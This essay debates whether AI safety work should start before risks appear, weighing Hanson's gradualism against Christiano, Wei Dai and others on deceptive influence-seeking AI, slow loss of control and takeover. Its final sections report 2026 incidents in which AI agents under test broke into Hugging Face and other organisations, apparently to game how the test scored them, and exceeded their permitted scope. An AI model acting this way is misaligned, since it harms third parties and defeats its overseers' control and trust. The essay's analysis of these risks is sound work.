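In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better. They appear to have complied. About 150 people then met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. They proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence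 grew that the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

The conference gave biologists safety rules before anyone was known to have been harmed, but this meant pausing some experiments for about seven months. It is hard to say whether the conference prevented a disaster, because most of the experiments turned out to be fairly safe. It also left biological weapons off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet Union was expanding a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

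Asilomar fits Hanson's advice quite well. The biologists acted before any serious accident, but they knew which bacteria and viruses they were using and could list the experiments that worried them. They also had time to act on what they knew. About three years passed between the first modified bacteria and the federal guidelines, whereas in Hanson's description of foom, the whole takeover lasts a few months at most.

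## If AI advances gradually, is early safety work still worth doing?

Hanson is puzzled that many people who doubt foom still want safety work to start now. They usually answer that progress can be gradual and still be too fast for people to fix problems as they appear.

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, but he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

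In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares gradual but fast progress to Mount Everest, where height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still steep. The post discusses Tom Davidson's model, which predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with AI far beyond human ability following within another year. The European Union took more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal to law. If it started a new law at the 20% mark and worked at the same speed, then on Davidson's timeline AI would be able to do every job before the law took effect.

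### How control could slip away gradually

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two relatively slow ways for AI to go wrong. He doesn't expect a catastrophe to look like one powerful AI taking its makers by surprise.

One argument for early safety work is that even gradual progress could go wrong, because trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn to persuade someone to vote for a candidate by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn that way to help the person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. As AI gets better at the measurable goals, police forces might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would correct some of this by choosing better measures, until the systems became too complicated for them to follow. Meanwhile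 many people would be getting richer, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would also fall behind the others economically and militarily.

Training might also produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well in training because good scores would help it gain influence, so tests might not distinguish it from one that simply does its job. At first it would be useful and look harmless. A few systems might fail openly, like an automated company that takes people's money and disappears. Later, when society depended on AI for almost everything, a war or a large cyberattack could set off many failures at once, and people might be unable to recover. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

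He also argues that warnings may not keep getting clearer. If developers are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and the next failure after the small ones could be irreversible. This directly challenges Hanson's rule of waiting until a problem appears in substantial form.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that older AIs might not keep newer ones in check. A new system only slightly better than the rest can't win a fight against them, so it has no reason to start one. But if the usual way of building AI produces systems with the wrong goals, most of the systems in use will eventually have them, and people can't rely on those systems to stop the others. The paper also accepts that gradual progress brings more warning, since some weaker systems will probably misbehave too early.

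### Wei Dai's four reasons

In 2017 Hanson wrote that foom still seemed to him the main reason for society to worry about AI risk. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, drafted a reply that August and posted it in 2019 as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. The post gives four reasons to work urgently on alignment, or making an AI's goals match what people want.

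Dai doubts that property rights will protect people once AIs are far more capable than humans, even if the AIs are spread around the world. He also expects alignment to make AI more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs are not aligned, aligned ones may never become competitive.

His third reason applies even if property rights hold. AIs may gain control of the economy at a pace that seems slow to them but leaves people little time to react. Suppose AIs control 1% of the economy and that part doubles in size every three months, while the part people control doubles every year. AIs would control half of the economy in a little over two years, without stealing anything.

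By the time human-level AI makes the difficulty of alignment obvious, superintelligent AI may be close. A superintelligent AI might be able to change people's beliefs and values through propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Dai doesn't know how he would protect his own mind from this without help from an equally capable AI.

Hanson mainly replied that AGI wasn't remotely close. He added that researchers in most fields ask for more money for their field, so the public can't simply believe them. Dai answered that he earned almost nothing from the subject and that Christiano was spending his own money on it. Christiano had given a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these predictions "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them. The ten-year period hasn't ended yet, but the forecasts look much less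 extreme now than they did in 2019.

Dai also gives a reason to start early that doesn't depend on AGI being close. He thinks the safest kinds of alignment require answers to hard philosophical problems, and finding them might take a century even if people start now. A clear ten-year warning would then come far too late. Hanson doubts that solving such problems would help much. Philosophers have also disagreed about some questions of value for much longer than a century, so if safe AI requires the answers, even an early start may not be enough.

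One of Dai's readers separated two problems that this debate often mixes. Companies have to make an AI controllable enough to be useful, because nobody will buy one that ignores instructions. They have much less reason to ensure that it would still act well if it no longer needed anyone's approval, and Dai's case for early work is mostly about this second problem.

### Decisions that come too quickly

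Forethought's Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century of technological progress is likely to happen in ten years. That would cause trouble even if developers solved alignment, because people would have to decide quickly what to do about new weapons, groups trying to seize power, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate the problem. At ten times the speed, its thirteen days would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours.

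If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But people would still think at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century with the same inventions but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

AI advisers could help with some of these decisions, but others can't wait for good advisers. Some dangers may arrive before good advisers do, and an agreement to share power may be possible only before then, presumably because whoever comes out ahead will have less reason to sign it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start now to spread data centers and chip production across democratic countries, develop AI tools for better decisions, and remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that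 governments will need years to build the ability to oversee AI that transforms society, so they can't wait until it exists to start.

Hanson's comparison with the year 1500 is a weaker objection to this kind of work. A government can hire technical staff for a regulator, or decide who may order an emergency shutdown, without knowing how a future AI will work inside. But the work is also less specific to AI, since a government that could act quickly and competently would be useful in a pandemic too.

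### Law, competition and the fear of change

Hanson sees no need for most early safety work, because people already live among organisations that are more powerful, and in many ways smarter, than they are. We rarely approve these organisations' actions in advance or know their motives, but law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. If a company harms people, they can sue it, stop buying from it or persuade others to avoid it. The owner of an AI that gets out of control also loses something valuable, so owners have good reason to be careful without being told.

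In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson measures failures of control by the "rents" that leaders take, which are what they gain from their positions at the expense of owners, customers and suppliers. Competition keeps these rents acceptable today. AIs might be harder to control, but he thinks people could tolerate rents two or four times as high. If poor control costs owners 5% of output now, a fourfold increase would cost them 20%. In an economy that doubled every three months, that would leave them about a month behind where perfect control would put them. Some AI ventures would have the equivalent of a coup, but each would be only a small part of the world.

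This depends on the coups happening separately. If 1,000 AI-run firms each had a 1% chance a year of escaping their owners' control, and the failures were independent, about ten firms would fail each year, and the chance of more than 30 failing in the same year would be less than one in a million. If all the firms used the same model and failed for the same reason, the average would still be ten a year, but a century might have 99 years with no failures and one in which every firm failed. The chance of at least one such year in three decades would be 26%.

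*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the more basic objection that experience managing groups of people is of very little use for managing an AI far smarter than any person or organisation. People who attempt a coup also need help from others, who may refuse or reveal the plot, while copies of one AI might do neither.

Hanson expects the coming economic transition to last roughly a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for ordinary software testing to find such problems. Until then, he suggests saving money and looking for better ways to control existing organisations, such as decision markets, in which people bet on the results of possible choices. He also worries that fear will stop progress altogether, as he thinks it did for most of what nuclear power could have offered. That worry is a better argument against slowing AI down than against early research, which a few hundred people can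 do without delaying anyone.

Hanson thinks much of the remaining worry is about values. Every generation gradually loses control of the world to the next, and wills and contracts have never prevented this, though older people can usually save enough for a comfortable retirement. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his comparison with people who fear that immigrants or rebellious young people will change their society. He thinks the worry is more about change in general than about AI.

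Some critics of AI probably want to lock in the values of the future, and Hanson is right to question that. But retired people are safe partly because the young are their children and neighbours, and expect to grow old themselves. AIs might have none of these reasons to honour people's pensions.

### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a position close to Hanson's but give governments a larger role. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they focus on how quickly people put those methods to use, and they expect that to take decades.

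Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in at most 3.5% of working hours. Developers took more than two decades to build self-driving cars because they couldn't let the cars learn from crashes.

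Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delays to expose dangerous AI before it can do much harm. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. Self-driving car companies with the worst safety records also mostly did worse in the market. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this hasn't happened in social media, where it is hard to prove which product caused a harm.

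"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that more research could show whether it is. The paper compares it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. A speculative risk can still deserve research, and the paper recommends that governments fund more work on many kinds of AI risk.

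The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when things go wrong. Many resilience measures, such as early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses against cyberattacks, would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or something far more dangerous. Other measures would help in one case but hurt in the other. Releasing models openly prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but makes a dangerous AI harder to contain. Restricting AI to a few developers makes containment easier, but concentrates power and could leave everyone dependent on models with the same weaknesses.

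This answers Hanson well because it justifies starting now without predicting lumps or dates. It is less useful for the problem that worries Christiano most, a system that behaves well until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that control without alignment won't be enough and that advanced AI won't spread slowly.

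In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledged that the argument from slow adoption is weaker for attackers, who don't have to retrain staff or reorganise a company before they use a new tool. Schools, hospitals and power grids could therefore be at real risk. Kapoor and Narayanan still preferred resilience to restrictions on AI companies, since the best open models were only months behind the leading closed ones, but they conceded that governments had done little to build resilience.

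### Did problems show themselves in time in 2026?

Two months later, from 11 to 13 July, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test would score them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April.

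Both companies responded by stopping some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, linked the pause to an agent that had gone beyond its limits on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

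Gradualists can find a good deal of support in this. The failures came from systems nowhere near able to take over the world, and they seem to have done limited damage. Developers gave up time and a product launch to deal with the failures. Regulators took an interest too, and in late September a US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies.

The victim noticed the break-in first, although Hanson expects owners to notice such things because they have the most to lose. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agent that went too far in September did so less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. More capable models may also be more likely to exceed their instructions. In UK AI Security Institute simulations reported by The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra,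 with some of its safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested attack in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model.

The attack on Hugging Face also involved hundreds of agents acting together, which is closer to the year when every firm fails than to a series of separate coups. It happened during testing, before OpenAI had released anything to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the danger to come from AI that people have put to use, but slow adoption gives little protection against accidents during testing.

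Some earlier safety work clearly helped. METR published its investigation about six weeks after the attack, which it could hardly have done if it had started hiring in July. People could prepare in this way without predicting the attack, as long as they expected that someone independent would eventually have to investigate something like it.

The pauses seem to have been short. By late 2026 OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's models were still improving quickly.

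OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its agents were probably behind it. The time horizons of the best models double about every 4.3 months, so they grow by roughly 5% in nine days. If they doubled every two weeks, they would grow by more than 50% in nine days, and by the end of a two-month investigation they would be about 20 times as long as those of the models that caused the attack.
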